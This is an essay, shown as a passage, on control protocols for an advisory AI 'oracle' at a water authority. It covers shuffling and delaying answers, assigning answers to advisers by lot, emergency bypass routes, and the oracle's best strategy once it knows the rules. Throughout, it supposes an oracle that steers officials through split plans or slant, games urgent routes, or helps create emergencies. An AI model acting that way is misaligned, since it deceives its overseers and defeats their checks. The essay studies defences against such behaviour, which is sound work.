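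The experiment doesn't show how much a random order reduces influence, if at all, because no group saw the platforms in a fixed order. Participants visited all three in one session, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted. They knew almost nothing about either candidate, and they answered the same eight questions four times, which may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for.

There is little independent evidence on whether influence accumulates. Both papers come from the same institute, and the researchers did not preregister the experiments on repeated exposure, meaning they hadn't published their methods in advance. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), which simulated a session of three searches on a debated topic, describes the effect of confirmation bias on attitudes over several searches as understudied.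 It seems fairly safe to assume that influence accumulates, but the size of the effect on a careful professional is unknown.

### All at once or one at a time

The authority still has to decide whether to release the shuffled answers together or spread them out. Spreading them out lets it stop early. If an adviser notices something suspicious after six answers, the custodian can keep the other six sealed. The chance that all four parts of the contract plan are among the first six is only 3%, and on average the last part arrives between the tenth and eleventh answers. In the original order, the plan would be complete after the seventh.

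But spreading out the answers turns the batch back into a sequence and gives people time to act between releases. If the authority releases one answer a week, the answer that the works has six years left has an even chance of reaching the board before the answer about refurbishment. Requiring people to wait before acting would stop the board from cutting the maintenance budget in the meantime, but everyone would wait longer.

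| | All at once | One a week | Each day, a 1 in 7 chance of releasing the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first answer to last | None | 77 days | 77 days on average, with a 14% chance of more than 100 |
| Cost of waiting at £20,000 a week | None | £220,000 | £220,000 on average |
| Chance to stop partway | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to act between answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Readers know when the next answer is due | Not applicable | Yes | No |

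In the earlier example of a hold, the expected harm from steering was £100,000. Releasing one answer a week would cost more than twice that, so it couldn't be worthwhile even if it prevented all steering. Releasing one a day would cost about £31,000, but would give the advisers much less time to notice anything between answers.

Random intervals make it harder to plan around a release. If people know that an answer is due on the Monday before a board meeting, a supplier or an official can prepare a campaign for that week. Random intervals add little protection against the oracle itself, because the shuffle already prevents it from knowing which answer will arrive before the meeting. They also don't change the order of the answers, and they make it difficult for the board to schedule its decision.

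Releasing everything at once avoids most of these problems, but the advisers will still read one answer before another. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, about 55% of people opened the first result and only about 15% opened the sixth. The authority can give each adviser a bound copy in a random order and ask for notes on all 12 answers, but it should not ask for an updated opinion after each one. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction as applying to people who give an estimate after each piece of information. Sarnoff also found that beliefs formed over a sequence became too extreme, by up to 15 points compared with a single revision from the same starting belief.

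Sarnoff suggests that simultaneous release may suit people who are sensitive to order, and gradual release might suit those who aren't. The experiment didn't test either policy. Since the authority won't know whether its advisers are sensitive to order, and gradual release takes a lot of resources, releasing everything together is the better default.

An authority that wants some chance to stop early can divide the shuffled answers into two packets of six and release them a week apart. This costs £20,000 and leaves only one gap in which anyone could act. The authority should write down beforehand what would justify withholding the second packet, such as a false statement in the first. Otherwise, an official who liked the advisers' opinions after six answers could find a reason to withhold the rest.

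## Choosing by lot which reader gets which answer

A shuffle changes the order of the answers, but every adviser still reads all 12. The authority can also assign answers to advisers by lot. The oracle then can't tailor an answer to a known reader, and an adviser who reads only part of the batch may never see a whole plan.

Suppose the oracle infers from published minutes that one adviser fears debt, and tailors three answers to that adviser. If the authority deals out twelve answers at random, three to each of its four advisers, that adviser has a 1 in 220 chance of getting all three tailored answers. This only protects against tailoring to an individual. If all four advisers fear debt, the oracle can tailor its answers to all of them at once.

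### Dealing the answers

The simplest lottery draws a reader for each answer separately. With four advisers, each of the last three answers in the contract plan has a 1 in 4 chance of going to the adviser who got the first, so the chance that one adviser gets all four is 1 in 64. If each adviser also reads the answers in a random order, the chance that one adviser gets the whole plan in the required order is 1 in 1,536, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways.

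Separate draws can be very uneven, with a 13% chance that at least one adviser gets nothing and a 22% chance that someone gets half the batch or more. A quota of three answers each prevents both, and it also stops any adviser from receiving all four parts of the contract plan. The quota protects against this plan more than the lottery does, because no adviser would get the whole plan even if the authority handed out fixed groups of three with no randomness.

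The lottery matters more for shorter plans. An oracle that guessed the fixed groups could fit a three-part plan into one of them. With a lottery and a quota of three, all three parts reach the same adviser 1 time in 55, and they arrive in the right order 1 time in 330. A two-part plan is much harder to stop, because both parts still reach the same adviser 18% of the time.

A single draw can both set the order of the answers and decide which adviser gets each one. After the authority pulls the 12 numbered balls, it can give the first three answers to one adviser, the next three to another, and so on.

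### Gaps in what each adviser knows

Splitting the batch can also hide the evidence that would have exposed the plan. With three answers each, the chance that the same adviser reads the answers to questions 1 and 12 is only 18%. Otherwise, one adviser learns that the works has six years left, another learns that a refurbishment would add more, and neither has any reason to connect the two.

Giving each answer to several advisers closes some of these gaps. Suppose a clerk randomly divides the answers into four groups of three. If each adviser reads two neighbouring groups (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1), everyone reads six answers. If each adviser skips a different group, everyone reads nine. The table assumes a separate shuffle for each adviser.

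| Answers per adviser | Chance that an adviser gets the whole contract plan | Chance that an adviser gets it in the required order | Chance that an adviser reads answers 1 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| 9 | 84% | 4% | 100% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Giving each adviser nine of the 12 answers seems the best choice for the authority. At least one adviser always reads about both the deadline and the refurbishment, and the chance of someone reading the plan in order falls to about a quarter of what it would be if everyone read everything. This quota does little against slant, which is almost as strong over nine answers as over 12. A quota of three makes more sense when the readers act separately, for example if four district engineers each decide a different matter.

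### When the board puts the plan back together

Even the strictest quota protects only the advisers, because a board that reads all four advisers' summaries gets every part of the plan. If the summaries arrive in a random order, and each covers its three answers in a random order, the board has a 1 in 24 chance of reading the plan in the required order, the same as if it had read the shuffled batch itself.

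The board at least reads the advisers' words instead of the oracle's. An adviser who writes "membranes take four years to build" may have left out a page of flattering detail, but might also have left out an important caveat.

Summaries can also make one source look like four. In the earlier example of slant, three answers move an undecided adviser from 50% to about 60%. If the board hears from four advisers at 60% and treats their views as independent, it will reach 84%, the same as one person who had read all 12 answers. Each summary should therefore state that it relies on the same oracle, and give the adviser's opinion both before and after reading the answers.

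To keep the board from seeing the whole plan, the authority would have to make it choose a treatment works using only part of the evidence, which would be strange.

### The cost in expertise

A lottery may send an answer to someone without the relevant expertise, such as an answer on drought to an accountant. Large academic conferences face the same problem when they assign papers to reviewers. Some have uncovered rings of authors and reviewers who arranged to review each other's papers favourably, which random assignment makes harder. Those reviewers were trying to get particular papers, whereas an oracle may be trying to get an answer to a particular reader. Limiting the chance of any one pairing helps against both.

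Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, set out the standard method. It chooses probabilities that make the expected quality of the matches as high as possible under a cap:

maximize Σ S_rp · F_rp, summed over every reviewer r and paper p

subject to:

Σ F_rp ≤ k, summed over papers, for each reviewer r

Σ F_rp = ℓ, summed over reviewers, for each paper p

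0 ≤ F_rp ≤ q, for every pair

Here S_rp is a score for how well reviewer r suits paper p, and F_rp is the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. No reviewer gets more than k papers, every paper gets exactly ℓ reviewers, and no pair has a probability above the cap q. The general version allows a different cap for each pair.

The algorithm must then turn these probabilities into an assignment that meets the quotas. Suppose reviewers A and B each have a 50% chance of getting paper 1 and a 50% chance of getting paper 2. Separate draws could give both papers to A. The algorithm instead treats the four reviewer-paper pairs as a loop, raising the probabilities of alternate pairs and lowering the others by the same amount until at least one reaches 0 or 1. In this case, a coin toss decides whether A gets paper 1 and B gets paper 2, or the reverse. In larger cases, the algorithm repeats this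 step until every pair is decided, weighting each random choice so that every pair keeps its intended probability.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data for 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. With each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper capped at 50%, the method kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who claimed to be interested in only one paper. Under ordinary assignment, even a reviewer who was only the eighth-best match for that paper could guarantee getting it this way, but the cap limited the chance to 50%.

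Conferences have since used random assignment on a large scale, often with a much looser cap. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that NeurIPS 2024, another machine-learning conference, kept 98% of the best match quality while capping the probability of any match at 90%. On average, a paper's most likely reviewer still had an 86% chance of getting it, so an author who guessed that reviewer would usually have been right. The organizers also added constraints to prevent randomization from adding poor matches. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that AAAI 2026, a general AI conference, matched 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers and kept 97.2% of the best match quality in its first phase.

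Match quality here is a prediction made before anyone writes a review. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used the expertise that reviewers reported afterwards. They studied AAAI 2022, which had a cap of 52%, and a workshop with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 50%. They estimated that removing the randomness would have made little difference to reported expertise at either. People may be poor judges of their own expertise, but this suggests that the predicted scores exaggerate how much randomness reduces match quality.

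The authority should expect to lose more match quality. If a cap of 50% keeps 90.8% of match quality, the replacement reviewers must score about 82% as high as the people they replace. A conference with thousands of reviewers can find such replacements, and the workshop covered a single subject, so most of its reviewers could probably follow most of its papers. Suppose each of the four advisers scores 1 on three of the answers, their specialty, and 0.4 on the rest. If each answer goes to one adviser, a cap of q keeps q + 0.4(1 − q) of the best match quality. That is 94% with a cap of 90%, 70% with a cap of 50%, and 55% with a cap of 25%, which is an equal lottery and the strictest cap possible with four advisers.

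The authority can set a pairing's cap to zero to rule out giving an answer to an adviser who couldn't understand it. But if only one adviser understands contaminants, the oracle can then work out who will read the answer to question 10.

### Where chance does less than a rule

*A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a way to get more randomness for the same loss of quality. A cap alone can leave the assignment less random than it could be. If three reviewers suit three papers equally well, a cap of 50% may give each paper two possible reviewers when it could have three with no loss of quality. The paper replaces F_rp in the quantity to maximize with a function such as F_rp − βF_rp², where β is a small positive number. Each further increase in a pair's probability then adds less to the total, so the algorithm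 spreads probability across more reviewers.

Spreading the probability doesn't stop every kind of collusion. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with 20,000 papers and counted pairs of reviewers who had asked for each other's papers and got them. Ordinary assignment produced 86 such pairs. Two randomized methods with a cap of 90% produced 86 and 117, while a third that penalized these pairs produced one. As with the quota of three, a rule against the specific danger worked better than randomization.

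The authority could also write a rule that keeps related answers from going to the same adviser. Jecmen and colleagues show how to keep closely associated reviewers off the same paper, and the same mathematics works with the roles reversed. If reviewers suspected the answers to questions 1, 3, 6 and 7, the authority could make sure that each adviser got exactly one of them. Dealing three answers to each adviser at random does this only 16% of the time. However, separating the answers would also make it harder for the advisers to notice the plan, and it would be wiser to investigate the suspicion before releasing anything.

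The match scores are another weak point. Conferences usually calculate them partly by comparing a paper's text with each reviewer's earlier work. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, by Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, examines how colluding researchers might exploit this. If the authority compared the answers with its advisers' past reports, the oracle could steer an answer to a particular adviser by using terms common in that adviser's reports. The authority should instead score the questions, which it wrote before the oracle answered.

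### Using the lottery as an experiment

Because answers are assigned by lot, the authority can compare readers who received different answers, or the same answers in different orders, as in a clinical trial. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the answers or their order probably caused the difference.

Comparing readers who got the same answers in different orders gives a clearer warning than comparing readers who got different answers. People who read that membranes often fail should think less of membranes than people who didn't, so a difference between those groups may show only that readers responded to the evidence. Two groups that read the same 12 answers in different orders have the same evidence, so careful readers should reach about the same conclusions, though this comparison can't detect slant in the answers themselves.

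The difficulty is finding enough readers. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average opinions, divided by the standard deviation of opinions within a group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 63 readers in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390. With two advisers in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 2.8 standard deviations, which is an underestimate for groups this small. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, as the changes did in Smith and colleagues' trial of warnings, the order would have to move the advisers by 70 points out of 100, a shift that would be obvious without statistics.

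Conferences have enough reviewers to detect subtle effects. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers to a permissive or a conservative policy on AI use. Across 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the permissive group wrote 199 more characters on average, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. The policy had little effect on scores, confidence or review quality. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes some of the variation between papers, but the experiment still needed nearly a thousand pairs to detect this small difference in length.

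Testing whether influence accumulates over several answers is even harder. Suppose one slanted answer moves opinion by 0.2 standard deviations and a second adds half as much. A study comparing people who read one with people who read both would have to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which takes about 1,570 readers in each group. This helps explain why Baum and colleagues found accumulation impractical to test. They considered testing it within subgroups of the population even less practical, and a handful of water engineers is a very small subgroup.

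The authority could recruit outside readers, but adding readers makes a leak more likely. If 126 people had access and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking in a given week, the chance of a leak within the week would be 72%. Running the test after the board has decided is safer. The result would come too late for that decision, but it could show whether to trust the oracle with another batch.

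A conference can also learn from its lottery without setting up separate groups. Saveski and colleagues estimated how other assignment rules would have performed by reweighting the actual reviews. If a pairing had a 25% chance under the actual rule and would have had a 50% chance under another, its review counts double in the estimate. Pairings that had no chance under the actual rule provide no direct evidence, so a loose cap also limits what the organizers can learn.

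### Readers who compare notes

All these comparisons assume that the answers one reader gets don't affect another reader's opinion. Saveski and colleagues consider this realistic for peer review, because most reviewers can't see each other's reviews until they submit their own. But four advisers who share an office may discuss their answers. If conversation halves the difference between two groups, the experiment needs four times as many readers, or about 250 in each group instead of 63.

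Saveski and colleagues also assume that a reviewer's judgement of one paper doesn't depend on the other papers the reviewer receives. With an oracle's answers, the authority is worried about exactly that dependence. It should therefore compare readers of whole sets of answers, since comparing one answer at a time could miss a plan that works only when several answers are combined.

Advisers who discuss their answers can also reassemble the plan before the board sees anything. Four advisers form six pairs, and if each pair independently has a 20% chance of discussing the answers, there is a 74% chance that at least one pair does. Jecmen and colleagues leave to future work the similar problem of reviewers who collude after receiving their papers.

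A permanent ban on talking would be hard to enforce, and it would stop the advisers from discovering that the deadline and the refurbishment are connected. The authority should instead ask each adviser to write notes and an opinion alone, and to hand them in before meeting the others to discuss all 12 answers. The written opinions preserve the comparison between readers, and the meeting lets the advisers look for connections between the answers.

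### Who answers for the decision

Dividing the answers among advisers also divides the responsibility for checking how the answers fit together. If the 25-year contract turns out badly, each adviser can truthfully say that nothing was wrong with the answers they read, and the board can say that it followed its advisers. This concern is based on reasoning about committees rather than an experiment with split answers, but guarding against it takes little effort.

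Before the draw, the authority should name one person, such as its chief engineer, to sign the final recommendation after reading all 12 answers and the advisers' completed opinions. Reading the whole batch will expose that person to any slant across the answers, so he or she should also record an opinion beforehand and explain any change in writing. The authority should attach a list of who read which answers to the recommendation, so that the board can see which connections between answers nobody could check.

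## Handling decisions that cannot wait

Sealing, reviewing, shuffling and dividing the answers takes weeks, and a water authority sometimes has only hours. If a tanker spills solvent into the river at noon, advice on which intake to use is useless two weeks later. The urgent route lets the authority release an answer before its hold has ended. It is probably the weakest part of the protocol, because an oracle that could get its answers sent by this route would avoid review until after people had acted on them.

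### Sorting questions before anyone asks them

The authority sorts each question when writing it, so the answer can't affect how long the hold lasts. It considers when it must act and whether it could undo the action. A reversible action usually does less harm, which justifies a shorter hold. Under the earlier formula, reducing the harm from £10 million to £5 million shortens the best hold from 1.8 weeks to about three days.

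| When the authority must act | If it can undo the action | If it can't undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| In two weeks or later | Short hold of three days | Full hold of two weeks |
| In three days to two weeks | Short hold of three days | Postpone the decision, or decide without the oracle |
| Within three days | Urgent route | Use the urgent route for a temporary action only, and hold any answer about a permanent one |

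These cut-offs come from invented figures, so another operator would need its own. All 12 questions about the new treatment works get the full two-week hold, because a 25-year contract is hard to undo. Even if the old works had only six years left, the hold would take up less than 1% of that time.

"Can undo" needs a written definition, such as being able to restore the previous situation within 30 days for less than £50,000. Closing a river intake passes this test. Cutting the maintenance budget for the old filters may not, because even if the board restores the money next year, the filters may be beyond repair by then.

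Several actions may also be irreversible together even if the authority could undo any one of them. Suppose it rents a small membrane unit during a drought, trains its staff to run it, and then lets its contract for filter sand lapse. It could cheaply reverse any one of these steps, but might not be able to cheaply reverse all three. The authority should apply the test to each new action together with the earlier ones still in force.

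An urgent question also needs its own session with a freshly reset oracle. If the custodian pulled one answer out of a sealed batch, the advisers would read that answer first, which would defeat the purpose of the shuffle. They might also act on it while the other 11 were still sealed.

If a sealed answer contains an unexpected warning, like the earlier one about a failing filter, the reviewer who finds it can send an engineer to inspect the filter without passing on the answer. If the engineer finds a crack, the authority can treat it as an emergency. If there is no crack, the oracle has caused the authority to do an extra inspection.

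### What can replace the delay

On the urgent route, people can do most of the checking before the emergency. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle allows this because it can only choose from a list of approved answers. Suppose the authority has five intakes along the river. After the solvent spill, it asks which one will have the cleanest water tomorrow morning, and the oracle can reply only with the name of an intake. That reply carries about 2.3 bits, too little for an argument or a carefully chosen detail.

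Armstrong and O'Rourke give a reward that suits this kind of question:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of permitted answers and r(o) is the rank of the chosen answer once the results are known. With five intakes, the oracle gets 1 for naming the cleanest, 0.75 for the second cleanest and 0 for the dirtiest. The authority can measure the water at all five intakes no matter which one it uses, and the episode ends with those measurements.

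Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward from what happens after people read its answer, so the choice of question matters a great deal. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone knowing the oracle's reply. They also accept questions that meet a weaker condition, which they call top answer preserving:

argmax 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o′))

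On both sides, o′ ranges over the answers in L, and ∅ is a blank answer. The condition requires that the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle left a blank still has the highest expected reward when it gives a real answer. The question about intakes passes, because naming one doesn't clean the water there. "Which neighbourhood will run short of water tomorrow?" fails, because if the authority announces the answer, people there will fill their baths, and that alone may cause the shortage.

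An approved list limits what the oracle can write, but the oracle can still choose the wrong answer, and the advisers get no reasoning to check. Every answer on the list should therefore lead to an action that the authority could tolerate even if it were wrong. "Use the northern intake" could be on the list if the works tests incoming water before treating it, but "Sign the supply contract" could not.

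Designers of emergency access to computer systems have proposed other substitutes for delay. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions until several people approve a request, with an immediate alert to the security team and a full log. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) would require verified evidence of an emergency before opening health records, and would then open only the smallest relevant set. The authority can borrow from both, although they are designs for protecting data and not tests of whether people make better decisions.

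The authority could require two named people to agree that there is an emergency, based on instrument readings and before either has seen an answer from the oracle. Suppose each would accept a false emergency 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it only 4% of the time, but if both have just read the same alarming answer, the figure could be close to 20%. Requiring two approvals also means that more real emergencies are rejected. If each person recognizes a real emergency 95% of the time, the two together approve only about 90%, and the authority has to handle the rest with ordinary engineering advice.

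A yearly quota stops the urgent route from gradually replacing the normal one. If real emergencies arrive independently at an average of two a year, only about 5% of years will have more than four. With a quota of four and five permitted answers each time, a year that uses the full quota has 625 possible series of answers. Reviewers could check all of them in advance for dangerous combinations, which they can't do for a batch of answers written in prose. But an official could use up the quota on trivial matters by June and leave nothing for a flood in November, so a fifth request should require a more senior signature rather than be refused automatically.

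Finally, the reviewers do their work afterwards instead of during the hold. The authority can make every action taken on the urgent route expire after two weeks unless the reviewers approve it. If they are too busy, the action lapses, whereas under most systems of later review it would continue.

### Quick to stop, slow to start

Starting something should require a longer delay than stopping it, because an unnecessary start may lead to a 25-year contract, while an unnecessary stop usually just wastes some time. One adviser should be able to suspend a tender at once, but restarting it should require two people and the full delay.

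The cryptocurrency lending service Compound showed in 2021 what can happen without this distinction. Holders of its token, COMP, voted on changes to its software. Blockworks explains that every change also had to go through a review and a waiting period, partly to prevent anyone from rushing through malicious code. On 29 September, an upgrade introduced a fault that paid some users far too much COMP. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the problem within hours, but any repair would take at least seven days.

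Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said in a post quoted by NewsBTC that nobody had a tool to switch off the payments. The company behind the service removed from its website the option to claim the tokens. According to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), users then claimed them directly through the underlying software, and about 280,000 COMP were at risk. Compound's newsletter records that the repair passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the upgrade, so disagreement did not cause the delay.

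The fault in the upgrade had gone unnoticed through the same review, vote and waiting period, which then delayed the repair. A switch that only stopped payments would have avoided much of the loss without letting anyone rush through new code. It would have had to act on the payments themselves, because removing a button from a website did not stop them. Similarly, an adviser who suspends a tender must be able to instruct the purchasing office, not just withdraw a memo.

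Delays before starting something are still useful. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that researchers warned Maker, another cryptocurrency lending service, that an attacker could borrow enough votes to take it over. Two weeks after the first warning, Maker activated a 24-hour delay on approved changes, which mitigated the problem. Compound's own delay may have helped it in July 2024, when a large investor proposed moving 499,000 COMP into a scheme that many members considered an attack. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) recounts that the two sides reached a compromise that cancelled both this proposal and a defensive one. It is hard to know how much the delay contributed, but members would have been in a much weaker position to negotiate after an immediate transfer.

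Some stops are dangerous, however, such as turning off a town's water. An oracle with a goal of promoting membranes could also issue a series of warnings that each suspended work on sand filters. The authority should define in advance what "stop" means for each activity, and a stop should lapse after a few days unless a second person confirms it.

### When the emergency is part of the plan

If the authority let four of its 12 answers skip the hold and chose them at random, the chance that they would be the four in the contract plan would be 1 in 495, as with the fact-checkers' sample. Choosing them by urgency would remove that protection if the oracle could influence which answers people consider urgent.

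The figure is optimistic even when the oracle has no such influence, because people don't choose urgent answers at random. Three of the four questions in the plan (1, 3 and 6) are about time, so a conscientious official who wanted to speed up the questions about deadlines would pick those three anyway.

An oracle could influence the sorting by reporting an emergency. Suppose an answer from an earlier batch mentions that the old works might fail within months. The authority released that answer properly, after a full hold, but the official who writes the next batch now marks every question about replacing the works as urgent. Even a true warning could have this effect if it vividly described a very small risk.

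The authority can protect itself by refusing to count anything the oracle has written as evidence of an emergency. It should use the urgent route only when the evidence comes from a source the oracle can't affect, such as a pressure gauge, a laboratory test or a notice from the regulator.

An oracle that creates an emergency is harder to protect against. In the earlier example, the board cut the maintenance budget after reading the oracle's answer that the works had six years left. If the filters failed the following winter, the gauges would show the failure and both approvers would correctly agree that the emergency was real. They would then ask for urgent advice from the system whose earlier answer helped to cause it. The authority should keep a list of actions it has taken on the oracle's answers and check it before using the urgent route. If one of those actions may have contributed to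 the emergency, the engineers should handle it without the oracle.

Even a few exceptions can remove the protocol's benefit if the oracle can influence which batches skip the hold. In the earlier example, 1% of batches contained a plan to steer their readers, and the best hold reduced the expected harm from £100,000 to £40,000 a batch. If a random 10% of batches skipped the hold, the expected harm would be £46,000, and the protocol would keep most of its benefit. But if the oracle could get exactly the batches that contained a plan onto the urgent route, the expected harm would return to £100,000, even though only 1% of batches were exceptions. The authority would still pay for holding all the others.

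The best-documented abuse of an emergency procedure among these cases took place at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose members voted on changes, and did not involve an AI. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that Beanstalk had an emergency procedure for making repairs quickly, which required a 24-hour wait and about two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022, after the wait had passed, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker about 80% of the votes, enough to approve a proposal that took effect immediately and moved the project's money to the attacker. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on such organizations, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Two days after the attack, Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, reported that the project was offering the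 attacker $1.8 million to return 90% of the funds.

The attacker didn't have to invent an emergency, because neither condition tested whether there was one. Nobody used the wait to stop the proposal, and anyone could borrow votes at the last moment to win the vote. Afterwards, Beanstalk required several designated people to approve changes. The water authority should likewise name its two approvers in advance, and nobody should be able to replace them during an emergency.

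### How exceptions become routine

Exceptions can also weaken a rule when nobody is attacking it. Hospitals limit who can open a patient's record, but staff can usually override the limit, often called "breaking the glass". *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that hospitals allow this because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and because getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

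In practice, staff override the limits in much more ordinary circumstances. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and concluded that overrides were too common to call exceptions. Hystad (2014), in the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, cites figures from eight hospitals that had two kinds of override. In one month, staff used the general override 54,096 times, accounting for 17% of all record openings, and the stricter one, meant only for emergencies, 67 times.

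The figure of 67 could mean that staff rarely use an emergency route when it is demanding. Hystad describes typical safeguards for such routes, including retyping a password, giving a reason and getting access for only a limited time. But staff may have avoided the strict route because the general one was easier. If the water authority has a strict urgent route but one employee also has a private login to the oracle, a low number of recorded emergencies would prove very little.

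Requiring a reason and showing a warning seem to deter some people. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, studied access to genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto from May 2009 to December 2012. Staff outside the authorized group tried to open a report 5,608 times. After a warning, they gave up 45% of the time and went ahead the other 3,071 times. The most common reason was "urgency", at 40%, and one person gave it for 134 out of 137 reports. The researchers point out that the word alone is not very informative, because some needs are more urgent than others.

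Many of these people probably had a good reason to look. In 52% of the explanations staff wrote themselves, they said they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. The list of authorized people may have been too short. Similarly, if the authority's engineers keep using the urgent route for the same kind of question, the authority may have misclassified it. A question about tomorrow's river quality, for example, could have a permanent approved list instead of needing the urgent route each time.

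An Australian audit found fewer overrides but weak supervision. The national system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict their records and clinicians override those restrictions in an emergency. Government News reports that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% were for the intended purpose. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) describes the same 8.2% as the share involving records that had any restrictions, so many of the others may have been mistakes rather than snooping. The rise is also hard to interpret because the system switched from opt-in to opt-out in 2019, according to ANAO, the national audit office. Even so, some cases looked like possible breaches, and neither the agency in charge nor the healthcare providers had reported any to the privacy regulator.

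Later review works only if there is little enough to review. Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse because it was so large and the reasons given were uninformative. Four urgent answers a year would be easy to review by comparison. But the prospect of review can discourage legitimate use. Hystad cites a survey in which 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them from reading information they should have read for their work. The authority should tell its engineers that reviewers will examine the oracle's answer first, and that using the route in good faith won't count against them.

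### Whether to have an urgent route at all

Staff may abandon a protocol in the first emergency it can't handle. Compound's delay held because software enforced it, but an authority depends on its staff to follow the rules. If solvent is in the river and there is no urgent route, someone may ask the oracle for a page of advice and act on it, with no approved list, second signature or record. Once that has worked, the staff may see little point in holding other answers either.

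The opposing argument is that one way around the hold is enough to defeat it. If the oracle can get its plan onto the urgent route, the authority still has to seal, review and delay every harmless batch but gets no protection from the harmful ones.

Of the steering that the normal protocol would stop, let a be the share that gets through because people abandon or bypass a protocol with no exceptions, and let s be the share that gets through because of the urgent route. If the route keeps people from bypassing the rest of the protocol, it improves protection whenever s is less than a, even before counting its value in real emergencies. Nobody has measured either share for an oracle, but we can say what would change them.

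The share s should be small when instruments can confirm an emergency, the oracle can choose only from an approved list, and the authority can undo its response. It will be large if the oracle's answers are the main evidence of urgency, or if people can use the route to start something permanent. The share a depends mostly on how often real emergencies occur and how good the alternatives are. An authority with experienced engineers on call can refuse to consult the oracle in a crisis without losing much, but refusing will be much harder if it has let those engineers go because the oracle was better.

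The water authority can therefore use different rules for different decisions. The 12 questions about choosing a treatment works should have no urgent route, because the choice takes years, the contract is nearly permanent, and any sudden deadline deserves suspicion. An urgent route makes sense for running the works from day to day, because spills and burst pipes are real emergencies, gauges detect them, and operators can reopen a valve. But it should cover only emergencies that already have an approved list. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the engineers should decide without the oracle, because a list written during the crisis would have had no more review than the oracle's answer.

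## Testing the protocol against an oracle that knows the rules

Shuffling gives the contract plan only a 1 in 24 chance of working, but an oracle that expected the shuffle would choose a different method. The water authority should therefore judge the protocol by the oracle's best remaining option.

### What the oracle knows

Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key. In this protocol, the result of the draw serves as the key. The authority will probably publish its rules so the public can check them, and a developer may later train the oracle on text that describes them. The result of the draw is much easier to keep from the oracle, because it doesn't exist until the answers are sealed.

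Assuming that the oracle knows the rules is also cautious, because an oracle that doesn't know them can't have more influence than one that knows them and makes the best use of them.

Researchers who study security patrols use a similar model. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes a defender who sets the odds of each guard placement and then draws one at random. The attacker knows the odds but has to plan before the draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that if the attacker saw the result before planning, randomizing could do no better on average than the best fixed placement.

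The oracle's choice has the same form. Let a be a complete set of 12 answers and d one possible result of the draw, which fixes the order and the readers. If M(a, d) is how far those answers move the board under that draw, the informed oracle can achieve

V = max over a of Σ P(d) · M(a, d), summed over every draw d

An oracle that saw the draw before answering could pick the best answers for each d separately. It would do at least as well as one that answered without seeing the draw, and in the contract example it would recover everything the shuffle took away if it could find a plan to fit each order.

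### From the plan to slant

Suppose the contract plan moves the board 10 points towards membranes on a 100-point scale if the advisers read it in the right order, and has no effect otherwise. Slant moves the board 0.5 points with each of the 12 answers, or 6 points in all, whatever the order. The oracle can use either strategy, but not both.

Without shuffling, the oracle uses the plan and gains 10 points. With shuffling, the plan is worth 10/24, or about 0.4 points, so the oracle switches to slant and gains 6. Its influence falls by 40%. A test that used only the plan would have shown a fall of 96%.

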